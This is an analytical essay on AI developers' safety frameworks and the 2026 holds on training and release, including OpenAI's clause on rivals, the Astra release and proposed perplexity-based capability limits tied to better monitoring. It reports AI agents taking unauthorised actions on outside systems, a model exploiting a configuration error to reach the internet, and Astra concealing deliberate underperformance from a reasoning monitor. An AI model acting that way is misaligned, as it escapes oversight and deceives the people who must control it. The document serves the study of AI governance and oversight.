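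An example shows how the argument works for one developer and what happens if several use it. Suppose six developers each receive a million harmful requests. Five careful developers block 99 per cent of them and let through 10,000 each, while the sixth blocks 50 per cent and lets through 500,000.

| Who loosens | Harmful requests answered | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 550,000 | |
| One careful developer, to 95 per cent | 590,000 | 7 per cent |
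| All five, to 95 per cent | 750,000 | 36 per cent |
| One careful developer, to 51 per cent | 1,030,000 | 87 per cent |
| All five, to 51 per cent | 2,950,000 | 436 per cent |

A developer that drops to 95 per cent answers five times as many harmful requests as before, but the total rises by only 7 per cent. The developer might call that increase too small to be meaningful. If the other four reason the same way, the total rises by 36 per cent. The test also becomes easier to pass as more developers loosen their safeguards, because each adds the same 40,000 requests to a larger total. When the last of the five loosens, the total has already reached 710,000, so the increase is under 6 per cent.

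The bottom two rows show that the duty to stay more protective would achieve little alone. A developer at 51 per cent is still stricter than the sixth, so nearly all the protection has to come from the limit on overall risk. To apply that limit well, OpenAI would have to count the loosening its own decision might prompt elsewhere, which the framework does not clearly require.

A good objection to this arithmetic is that it treats every answered request as a separate harm. If one developer blocks a determined attacker, the attacker will try another. Suppose each attacker tries one of the careful developers and, if blocked, makes one attempt with the sixth. When the careful developers block 99 per cent, 50.5 per cent of these attackers get help. When all five drop to 95 per cent, 52.5 per cent do, a relative increase of only about 4 per cent. If attackers can keep retrying with the sixth developer,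 almost all of them succeed in either case, so the careful developers' safeguards make hardly any difference.

This reply is weaker if the weakly guarded system is less capable than the others, because an attacker who already has a poor system may gain a lot from a better one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, in tests by the security company Irregular, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware, while OpenAI's previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. Someone with unrestricted access to a model like Sol would still have had good reason to want Astra. Both models would count as at least High, so a rival's release of a Sol-like system could trigger the clause even though OpenAI would still control most of the extra danger from Astra.

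The reply also fails for harm that a model causes on its own initiative. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against both malicious users and misaligned models, which act against their developers' or users' intentions. A misaligned model at OpenAI is no less dangerous because a rival has one too. But the clause covers "the level of safeguards" in a capability area without separating the two kinds of safeguard. A narrower clause would apply only to misuse, and only where the rival's system was about as capable as OpenAI's.

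### Criticism and OpenAI's defence

Fortune (2025) reported that safety and security experts were divided over the framework when OpenAI published it. Some praised its clearer risk categories and its attention to newer threats, such as models that evade safeguards. Critics of the clause on rivals included Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with threats from advanced AI. The clause came with other changes to what OpenAI would release, as the company had previously said it would not release a model that presented more than a "medium risk".

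OpenAI defends the clause within its text, saying it would stay more protective than the other developer "to avoid a race to the bottom". This limits the race, since developers following the rule could not weaken their safeguards to the level of the least careful developer, but they could still go a long way towards it.

A more basic criticism is that the original requirement is unclear. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the High standard "super vague" and says it does not show what level of assurance would suffice. The framework's text supports this criticism. It lists possible safeguards and ways to test them, but only as illustrations, and it sets no pass marks. If the criticism is right, outsiders would struggle to tell whether OpenAI had lowered a requirement, because the company could accept weaker safeguards as sufficient without using the clause.

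### Whether OpenAI has used the clause

OpenAI does not cite the clause in its public accounts of Astra, the release where the clause would have been most useful. It justifies the release by the strength of the safeguards and does not claim that a rival's carelessness permitted weaker ones. Since the clause requires a public acknowledgement, the lack of one is fairly good evidence that OpenAI has not used it. The quieter route through baseline risk leaves no public trace, so the lack of an acknowledgement is not evidence about whether OpenAI has used that route.

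The clause was still in force when OpenAI released Astra in September 2026. OpenAI had said in August that it would revise the framework, but version 2 appears to be the latest it has published.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, has no clause on rivals. It does not repeal the clause in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) wrote "remains the foundation" of its approach, and the two documents apply side by side. Under the newer document, OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, and it lists no exception for careless competitors. An adjustment under the old clause would therefore not automatically satisfy the newer document, although OpenAI decides what is acceptable under both. The newer document also has stricter rules for its own revision, requiring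 OpenAI to publish material changes and its reasons for them within 30 days.

### What a Critical rating required

For cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

Under the framework, OpenAI had to "halt further development" of such a model until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. This is an odd relaxation condition because OpenAI could satisfy it by writing a standard. The requirement that the safeguards work came from a more general rule that they must sufficiently minimise the risk during development. OpenAI had specified security controls and example safeguards only for High models. It expected to update the framework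 before any model reached Critical, which would have been the natural time to add the missing standard.

Some critics thought a model had reached Critical before OpenAI said so. In July 2026, after an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Fortune (2026) that the model appeared to meet the Critical criteria. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, another advocacy group, thought a plain reading of the framework supported that view. The Midas Project had made a related complaint in February, accusing OpenAI of not keeping its safety commitments for GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model rated High for cybersecurity (Fortune, 2026).

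### How OpenAI applied it to Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, a model that had played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. Without waiting for proof that Astra had crossed the threshold, OpenAI tightened its controls on network access and model weights, began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent, and paused internal activities that did not yet meet the new requirements.

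That was a partial halt, since work that met the new controls went on. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required, but the framework used the word "halt". OpenAI could answer that it had specified the new controls by the time it announced the finding, so any work that complied with them could already resume. That reading is defensible, but it means the halt lasted almost no time, and it assumes that the new controls amounted to a Critical standard.

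Outsiders had little to compare the safeguards with. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, described some requirements in useful detail. If monitoring raised a top-priority alert and staff could not show within 30 minutes that the alert was false, they were expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored. A significant number of Astra's training and testing jobs were still on hold.

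OpenAI had also stopped some training for two weeks, but that was because of the Hugging Face incident, before it had settled Astra's rating. It held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for longer, and restarted it on 28 August after putting new safety and security requirements in place. Four days after the restart, *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating and set out what safeguards at that level had to achieve. They had to "robustly prevent" malicious users from developing serious attacks, and to detect and contain dangerous actions by the model itself. Neither goal has a measurable threshold.

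The rating itself looks cautious. Astra broke into a hardened browser after 29 hours and needed another 12 to adapt the attack to the official release. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of Irregular's seven hardest challenges. A company trying to avoid the Critical label could have cited those results to argue for a lower rating.

The evidence that the safeguards were sufficient is more mixed. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to bypass its cyber restrictions, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56 per cent of tests, while Astra never did. Four outside testing companies found no bypass that met OpenAI's criteria for severity, but OpenAI found new bypasses in its own searches and then took steps to block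 them.

But Astra was also better at hiding what it was doing. OpenAI told both models to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to conceal it. A monitor that read only their written reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors and fewer than 11 per cent of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch covert underperformance reliably. The framework requires the case for a model's safeguards to hold up against any ability to undermine them that testing reveals. OpenAI argued that the case for Astra's safeguards did, because Astra had behaved better than Sol overall and monitors that could see its actions as well as its reasoning caught every attack in one of the relevant tests. The UK AI Security Institute found abilities that could help Astra evade monitoring, but did not test whether it would succeed.

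OpenAI's leadership weighed all this and, on the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, released Astra on 3 September with tighter limits on its most advanced cyber abilities. OpenAI keeps the fuller report behind the decision internal, partly because it contains details that could help attackers. Outsiders can therefore see that OpenAI added substantial safeguards before release, but they cannot tell from the framework whether those safeguards were enough.

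OpenAI had expected to update the framework before it had a Critical model, but it did not. On 18 August, eleven days after the company had raised the possibility of a Critical rating, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was under way. OpenAI acknowledged that meeting the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It will write the next conditions for a Critical model knowing how the last ones affected its research, and the same revision could keep, tighten or widen the clause on rivals.

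## Models held back in 2026 until safeguards improved

Anthropic and OpenAI announced several holds in 2026, meaning temporary stops on training or releasing a model. They usually explained in a sentence or two what would end each one. OpenAI fixed one summer pause at two weeks, and Anthropic set a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to help improve later ones. Most of the other holds effectively end when the company decides its safeguards are good enough.

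### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with far greater hacking ability than the company's public models. Anthropic wrote in the system card, a report on the model's tests, that it had decided against general release because of the model's "large increase in capabilities". It instead gave the model to a limited set of partners for defensive security work, in a programme called Project Glasswing. It said its findings would inform the release of later models and their safeguards.

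It also planned to launch those safeguards with "an upcoming Claude Opus model", from a less powerful line, and refine them there because that model would not pose the same level of risk as Mythos Preview. WaveSpeed, an AI vendor that quoted the plan, took it to mean that the public would get a better-protected Opus model and that Mythos Preview would stay private.

The plan lacks most of the parts of a relaxation condition. The commitment (no general release) is clear enough, and so is the likely source of evidence (experience with the safeguards on a weaker model). But Anthropic did not attach a test or a pass mark to either statement, or name anyone to judge the results. It could have found that the safeguards worked badly and still have done everything it described.

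On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Launches Mythos-Class Models After Developing Safeguards* reported that Fable 5 passes queries to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 if they concern cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation, which means training another model on Fable 5's answers. Anthropic also released Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with the cyber safeguards lifted, to users who already had Mythos Preview. It planned to widen access through a programme for trusted users.

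In June, Anthropic gave the public most of the abilities of the model it had withheld in April and tried to filter out the dangerous ones. Anthropic explains on the product page for a later version, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, that it developed the Fable models to "release Mythos-level capabilities more broadly".

The June release carried out part of the April plan. Anthropic had moved from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8 by then, so it had at least one model that was less dangerous on which it could try the safeguards. It also added a protection when it loosened the restriction, and did not argue that the danger had been exaggerated or that a careless rival had made caution pointless. The release was therefore a more orderly loosening than the rewrite of Anthropic's scaling policy four months earlier.

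It is harder to judge whether the protection was strong enough. A filter of this kind fails when someone disguises a hacking request so well that Fable 5 answers it when Opus 4.8 should have. The useful evidence is how much effort a skilled attacker needs to do that. Neither of the April statements specified how much effort would be enough, so even an excellent test result in June could not have shown that the safeguards met a level set in advance.

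The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #75* explained why the filter on Fable 5 mattered. Fable 5 is the same model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic had decided posed too great a cyber risk for public release. If people could easily get round the filter, they would have much the same access that Anthropic had refused to give them.

The week before the release, President Trump had signed an executive order asking developers to give the government new models 30 days before general release. Lawfare later reported that on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Because the government was using its own powers for its own reasons, neither the withdrawal nor the return is evidence about whether Fable 5 had reached the standard Anthropic had in mind in April.

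### How OpenAI ended its September pause

Both companies paused some training in the summer after their agents took unauthorised actions on outside systems. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that for several weeks Anthropic stopped using its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks. Anthropic wanted time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen the barriers around its test systems. By 1 September it had restarted most of this training, but some high-risk environments remained paused pending a manual review or better monitoring tools.

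Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet "security exit criteria" before returning to its old job. These criteria were a small-scale relaxation condition, although they applied to staff rather than models. Anthropic could probably write similar criteria for a training run.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, welcomed the summer pauses as a first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

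OpenAI paused again later that month, this time stopping the training of its latest models. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reported that the decision came hours after OpenAI disclosed a review of several incidents in which its agents had gone beyond what users asked on federal government websites. OpenAI later said, more specifically, that it paused because one of its research models had used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet.

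While this pause was still in force, OpenAI said publicly that it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place. It also expected to have to "hit pause" again as AI developed.

Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that OpenAI then tightened its security and barred internet access. Next, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. One was in Brotli, a data compression tool used so widely that attackers could have exploited the flaw well beyond OpenAI. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October.

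By OpenAI's account, it met its own condition because it had more safeguards than before and was confident in them. Meeting that condition doesn't show much, since a single new safeguard would count as "additional" and only OpenAI can report its own confidence.

The break-out exercise is better evidence than the company's confidence because it could have gone badly. In a sense it did, since OpenAI's agents found flaws, which OpenAI then repaired. In the Carnegie example of a good condition, the attackers must try hard and fail, and Reuters did not report a further round in which the agents failed. Finding flaws shows that the search was serious, but fixing them is only weak evidence that no others remain.

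Earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had also found several vulnerabilities in a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes when they published their findings on 22 October.

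The pause lasted less than a week, but OpenAI announced its end only on 23 October, 22 days after training had restarted. Until then, even a precise condition for resuming would have been of little use to outsiders, because they did not know there was a decision to check. OpenAI could have avoided this by publishing its evidence a few days before it resumed training.

### The holds announced on 30 November

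At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for AI legislation and listed steps Anthropic had taken towards them, including three holds. Version 3 of Anthropic's policy had removed the general duty to pause, so the company could choose how each hold would end.

| What Anthropic is holding back | What ends the hold | Measure that press accounts reported |
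|---|---|---|
| General release of new frontier models | Anthropic's judgement that its misuse classifiers are good enough | None |
| Pretraining of its next model | The arrival of January, unless Anthropic is dissatisfied with its progress | At least six weeks, but no measure of progress |
| Use of a new frontier model in capabilities research | The passing of time | 14 days |

The pause in releases is the closest to a true relaxation condition. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as explaining that Anthropic had paused general release until it could improve its misuse classifiers, because it had found they were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models ...". The pause has no end date and continues by default until the classifiers improve. Its weakness is that Amodei gave no figure for the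 "standard" in that passage. The pause should end because of evidence, but Anthropic decides what that evidence must show.

Amodei also said that Anthropic had delayed giving its own staff full use of one frontier model. The company limited the model's use while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls. He described the work done during the delay but again did not state what conditions would end it.

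Anthropic postponed pretraining of its latest model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model, in which it learns from a huge body of data. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the aim was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Anthropic could delay further "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January".

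Under that wording, the delay ends and training goes ahead in January unless Anthropic decides that it is dissatisfied, in which case it can extend the delay. If the evidence in January is ambiguous, as evidence about AI risk often is, the default favours training. Anthropic could have reversed this default by promising to wait until it was satisfied, which would have required only a small change in wording and no new measurements.

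Anthropic did describe the work it wanted to finish. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that lists it:

- finding and fixing vulnerabilities
- setting up highly restricted computing clusters for sensitive models
- cleaning the data and the reinforcement-learning environments used in training
- replacing software from other suppliers with Anthropic's own

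The company was also moving more than 100 technical employees to safety and security work. The headcount and the list are useful measures of effort, but readers can't tell from them how much of the work has to be complete before training can begin.

Some early coverage treated two of the holds as one, which made the conditions harder to follow. Johnson's opening paragraphs describe the six weeks as a delay in releasing a model. Nolan's (2026) headline, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, does the same, although the article's text correctly refers to training. Anthropic could start pretraining in January and keep its release pause for months afterwards, or do the reverse. A reader who confused the two holds would then think that it had broken a promise.

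Of the three, only the 14-day wait ends purely by date. It begins when Anthropic finishes training a model that "advances the frontier", a phrase that leaves some room for judgement. During the wait, the company will not use the model for research to make future models more capable. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) described the wait as experimental. Amodei wants legislation to set a longer wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend.

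A fixed wait is easy to check for anyone who knows when training ended and when the research began. Both dates are internal to Anthropic, but the company has given outside evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access", so they may be able to confirm them. Researchers get two weeks to study the model, and the wait does not extend automatically if they find a problem. If they find something alarming on the thirteenth day, the research will still start on the fifteenth unless someone makes a new decision to stop it.

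The 14-day wait may still matter more than the longer training delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a forecasting model to estimate the effects of both. The training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The 14-day wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks, if Anthropic kept applying the wait as progress accelerated.

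Amodei, by contrast, called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both views can be right, because a six-week delay can hurt a company commercially while changing little about when dangerous systems arrive. The delay was also meant to do more than gain time. If Anthropic uses it to make the next model's weights much harder to steal, the delay will have been worthwhile even if the forecast is right. That is a reason to judge the delay by the security achieved, and therefore to state in advance how much security would be enough.

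Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, wrote that day that the company had taken a similar step with its next flagship model, according to *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026).

### Secrecy as a reason not to publish a threshold

A company might keep its standard for misuse classifiers private because attackers would read it. OpenAI gave a similar reason for keeping its fuller report on Astra internal. Publishing the test prompts would help attackers a lot by showing which disguises the classifier recognises, but publishing only a pass mark would help them much less.

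Suppose a developer promised to resume releases once fewer than one in 1,000 harmful requests got past its classifiers. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, testers would need to make about 3,000 representative attempts with no successes. An attacker who read the threshold could calculate that, if the rate were exactly one in 1,000 and attempts were independent, about 700 tries would give an even chance of getting through. That estimate is useful to the attacker, but it doesn't show which attempt will work, and the developer can block accounts that keep trying.

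A stronger objection is that this pass mark may measure the wrong thing. Attempts are not independent, because someone who finds a universal jailbreak can reuse it, so a classifier could stop 3,000 ordinary attempts and fail almost completely the next day. Counting the hours experts need to find a universal jailbreak might be better, but the result would depend heavily on which experts the developer hired.

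This uncertainty is the best argument for leaving a threshold unpublished. A developer that commits to a poor test may have to release a model it has come to distrust, or hold back one that is safe. Models' abilities can also change faster than the tests for them. In March 2026 Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 was "far better at identifying and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them". A standard for classifiers written then would probably have needed rewriting almost at once, because a month later Anthropic had Mythos Preview. Lifland, discussing government decisions to block models, also thinks the science of risk assessment is too immature to avoid contested judgement calls.

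But the argument does not apply equally to everything Anthropic is holding back. It is strong for alignment, since there is no agreed way to score how well a model's behaviour matches human intentions, least of all before the model exists. It is weaker for security, because Anthropic could name the projects that must be finished without revealing the flaws that remain. It is weakest for misuse classifiers, because Anthropic found that they fell short of the standard it thought necessary, which it could hardly have done without some measurement and at least a rough idea of what would be enough.

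Anthropic has also accepted a comparable loss of secrecy before. When it launched Fable 5, it did not tell users when the model downgraded their requests for help with developing frontier language models. After complaints, it announced the next day that it would tell them every time this happened, and would give a reason to software developers who use the model directly, as Fortune (2026) reported. This instant feedback is more useful to someone probing a filter than a published pass mark would be. The comparison is imperfect, because those requests raise different worries from hacking or biological weapons, but it suggests Anthropic does not consider every detail of its safeguards too dangerous to reveal.

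Anthropic could get some of the benefit of publishing its threshold without informing attackers. It could give the threshold to the outside evaluators when a hold begins and let them state publicly at the end whether the results met it. The company could still change the threshold during the hold, but the evaluators would know. The public would have to trust the evaluators, but that is easier than trusting the company that wants to release the model.

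Full publication would also support the "Race to the Top" that Amodei describes in his account of how Anthropic does good. He argues that a responsible company can start such a race, in which others adopt its published safety methods and the public oversees AI better because the company shares its analysis of the risks. Rivals can copy a six-week delay, but they can't match a standard for misuse classifiers without seeing it.

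Amodei also thinks the government should be able to block dangerous models through a well-defined process that avoids "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". It is fair to hold a government's procedures to a higher standard than those of a company restraining itself, because a government can force a company to stop, but the same concern applies to the training delay. If Anthropic begins pretraining in January without having said what its security work needed to achieve, outsiders won't be able to tell from the start date alone whether that work succeeded or the company grew tired of waiting.

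## Proposed capability limits that rise as monitoring improves

Each hold in 2026 covered a single company, which usually decided when to end it. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a common arrangement for all the leading developers. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), he asked them to agree on a first capability limit for their models and on "what concretely we'd need to achieve before going beyond it". Further limits would follow. Developers who adopted this proposal would write each commitment together with the condition for loosening it, ideally before any of them had finished a model that exceeded the limit.

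### Perplexity and log-perplexity

Pachocki would base the limits partly on perplexity, a score for how well a language model predicts text. During pretraining, a model learns to predict each token (a word or fragment of a word) from the tokens before it.

Raschka (2026) uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" to explain how to calculate perplexity in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. A tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The tester does the same for every token, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averages the results. That average is the log-perplexity, which researchers also call the loss. Raising *e* to that power gives the perplexity.

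Suppose a model gives "really" a probability of 1 in 4, "like" 1 in 2 and "chocolate" 1 in 8. The negative logarithms are 1.39, 0.69 and 2.08. Their average, the log-perplexity, is 1.39, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each of the three words a probability of 1 in 2 would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

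A lower score means a stronger model, so a limit on capability would be a minimum score. Lowering that minimum would let developers build more capable models.

Pachocki published scores for OpenAI's models, measured on internal code that the company keeps out of training. The last two columns below are calculated from the first. The final column is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens.

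| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | 37 per cent |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | 40 per cent |
| A recent model that produced groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 2.14 | 47 per cent |
| Where Pachocki expects new capabilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50 to 51 per cent |

The far end of that range is 0.08 below the recent model, the same as the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Pachocki does not know what the new capabilities will be, and he thinks developers may not be testing for them today.

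That uncertainty is a good reason to want a general measure. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for dangers already identified, such as cyberattacks, whereas a limit on perplexity would also apply to a model whose dangers nobody had foreseen. Developers can also watch the loss fall during pretraining, so they would know when a model was approaching the limit. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, collected early reactions. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural metric for limits. Another METR employee, speaking personally, preferred limiting perplexity to limiting computing power, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same amount of computing power.

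### What would allow developers past the limit

Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would stay within the limit until "our ability to understand and monitor AI behavior achieves a certain concrete milestone". His example of such a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. He expects today's methods of checking alignment to get worse as models improve, and models to become more aware of being tested. Astra hid deliberate errors from a chain-of-thought monitor, which supports the first concern.

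Eight days later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman adopted the idea as company policy in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026). Their two principles were to limit how capable superintelligence may become relative to people and to require OpenAI to show that safeguards are sufficient before passing each threshold. Constantin reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

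Altman and Brockman would let the limits loosen as safety methods improve and as human abilities grow. Tying the limits to human abilities could undermine them. If human ability includes what people can do with AI tools, every stronger model would make people more capable, and a limit defined relative to people would rise too. OpenAI could avoid this by measuring people without those tools, but then it would have to explain how it expects human abilities to grow.

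Both essays leave the main terms open. Pachocki mentions 0.68 to 0.70 as the range where new capabilities can be expected, but doesn't propose it as the first limit. Constantin noted that Altman and Brockman did not say where the limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rule. Downes (2026), in a commentary on *People must remain in control of the future*, called the essay a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. The criticism is accurate about OpenAI's present obligations, because the company can't be bound by a number it hasn't named. It is less fair to the proposal, which would require developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before they pass each threshold.

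The commitment needs a test for the milestone as well as a number for the limit. A company could meet the milestone of "the development of a successor" to today's monitors with a successor that works badly. OpenAI's rule for Critical models had a similar flaw, since the company could end the required halt just by specifying a standard.

A better milestone would state how well the new monitor must perform. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* describes tests of whether some AI agents are harder to monitor than others and whether stronger monitors can extract more information from the same signals. Building on such tests, an evaluator could instruct models to misbehave in secret, then measure how often the monitor catches them and how often it raises a false alarm. Developers could set the required rates for both in advance.

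Even so, developers would have to test the monitor on models within the limit before relying on it for models beyond the limit. The monitor that missed most of Astra's deliberate errors had caught nearly all of those made by the earlier model, Sol. If OpenAI had set its milestone using Sol, the monitor would have passed and then failed on the next major model. Raising the limit in small steps would reduce this danger, because developers could repeat the test after each step. Pachocki's plan for successive limits would allow this if the limits were close enough together.

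A rival might also refuse to take part. OpenAI argues that shared rules would keep cautious developers from falling behind, and it mentions the competitive disadvantage of its own September pause. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a plan in which one developer pauses and then resumes training if the others do not follow. He also points out that this exit would be hard to apply, because the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about whether its rivals were preparing to pause or waiting to see if it gave in.

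### Capability that the score misses

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed OpenAI's openness and published Anthropic's loss curve in return. But Kaplan (2026) argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The main one is that loss measures only pretraining, so it does not reflect later gains from reinforcement learning, which developers use to make the model better at tasks such as writing code. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's internal capability index, where higher is better.

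| Model | Log-perplexity after pretraining | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on capability.

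This gap matters a great deal over time. Don't Worry About the Vase observed that the loss of OpenAI's models changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A limit set slightly below GPT-4's loss in 2023 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but permitted most of what OpenAI achieved in those years, including the whole shift to models that reason step by step.

Vladimir Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much progress would continue under a fixed limit on perplexity. He used 19 reasoning models with publicly available weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year over roughly the same period. So under such a limit, models would still improve at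 about 52 per cent of that pace, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 35 to 75 per cent.

Ivanov concludes that such a limit could at most halve the speed of progress if the result carries over to the leading companies, which he is unsure of. If pretraining were capped, companies would probably put more money and staff into reinforcement learning, so the slowdown could be smaller. He also thinks that halving the pace might be the right amount. That is a fair defence of the limit as a way to gain time, but it does little to support the relaxation condition, which assumes that people can still monitor models until monitoring improves. Models improving at half speed may exceed what people can monitor before anyone crosses the limit.

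Kaplan also expects a cap on pretraining to push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. A badly designed training environment can reward a model for behaviour nobody wanted. Anthropic has thousands of training environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. A cap meant to protect people's ability to monitor AI could therefore make AI harder to trust.

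Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that companies could also use the waiting time to improve their training methods. They could then apply everything they had learned at once when the milestone arrived. The first model past the limit might be much stronger than the last one before it, which would make evidence from the weaker model a poor guide to whether the new monitor will work.

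Pachocki's proposal could address this, since he wants limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". Kaplan suggests what the others might be: a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The limit would cover cases like o3 if it applied as soon as a model crossed the threshold on any one measure. But developers would need to decide on that rule beforehand, because if they could choose between measures after seeing the results, they could pick one that let the model through.

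Of these, the ability to evade monitoring is closest to the reason for having a limit. Perplexity could still be useful because a model that recognises a test might hide its abilities, while a low loss is much harder to conceal during pretraining. Perplexity could also give earlier warning. It would work best as a rough outer limit, with more direct tests inside it.

### Comparing scores between companies

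A common limit also requires companies to measure log-perplexity on the same scale. Log-perplexity is an average per token, and companies split text into tokens differently. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (David Manheim, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. This lowers Anthropic's average and would make its models look closer to any fixed limit.

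Suppose two models predict the same passage of code equally well, each with negative log probabilities that add up to 760. One company splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and reports a log-perplexity of 0.76. The other splits it into 1,200 and reports 0.63. The second model would appear to have passed through Pachocki's entire range, although it predicts the passage no better than the first. Dividing by the number of characters instead would give both models the same score.

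OpenAI employees answered that the adjustment was easy and that they had not made a specific proposal. The arithmetic is indeed easy, and Ivanov made a similar adjustment for his 19 models. Manheim objected that a good-faith attempt at a common rule should not leave rivals to explain why the rule must be corrected to be fair to them. His complaint is about OpenAI's approach, but it matters for a voluntary agreement because rivals have to believe that the rule was not designed to slow them down.

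Kaplan explains that each company also measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare how fast two companies' scores are falling but not the scores themselves. Even OpenAI's own series may not be fully consistent, because the company changed how it splits text into tokens after GPT-4, starting with GPT-4o. Don't Worry About the Vase reports a concern that the published scores may not correct for this change. The philosopher Toby Ord wondered whether the shape of OpenAI's curve was partly an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that it has little test data.

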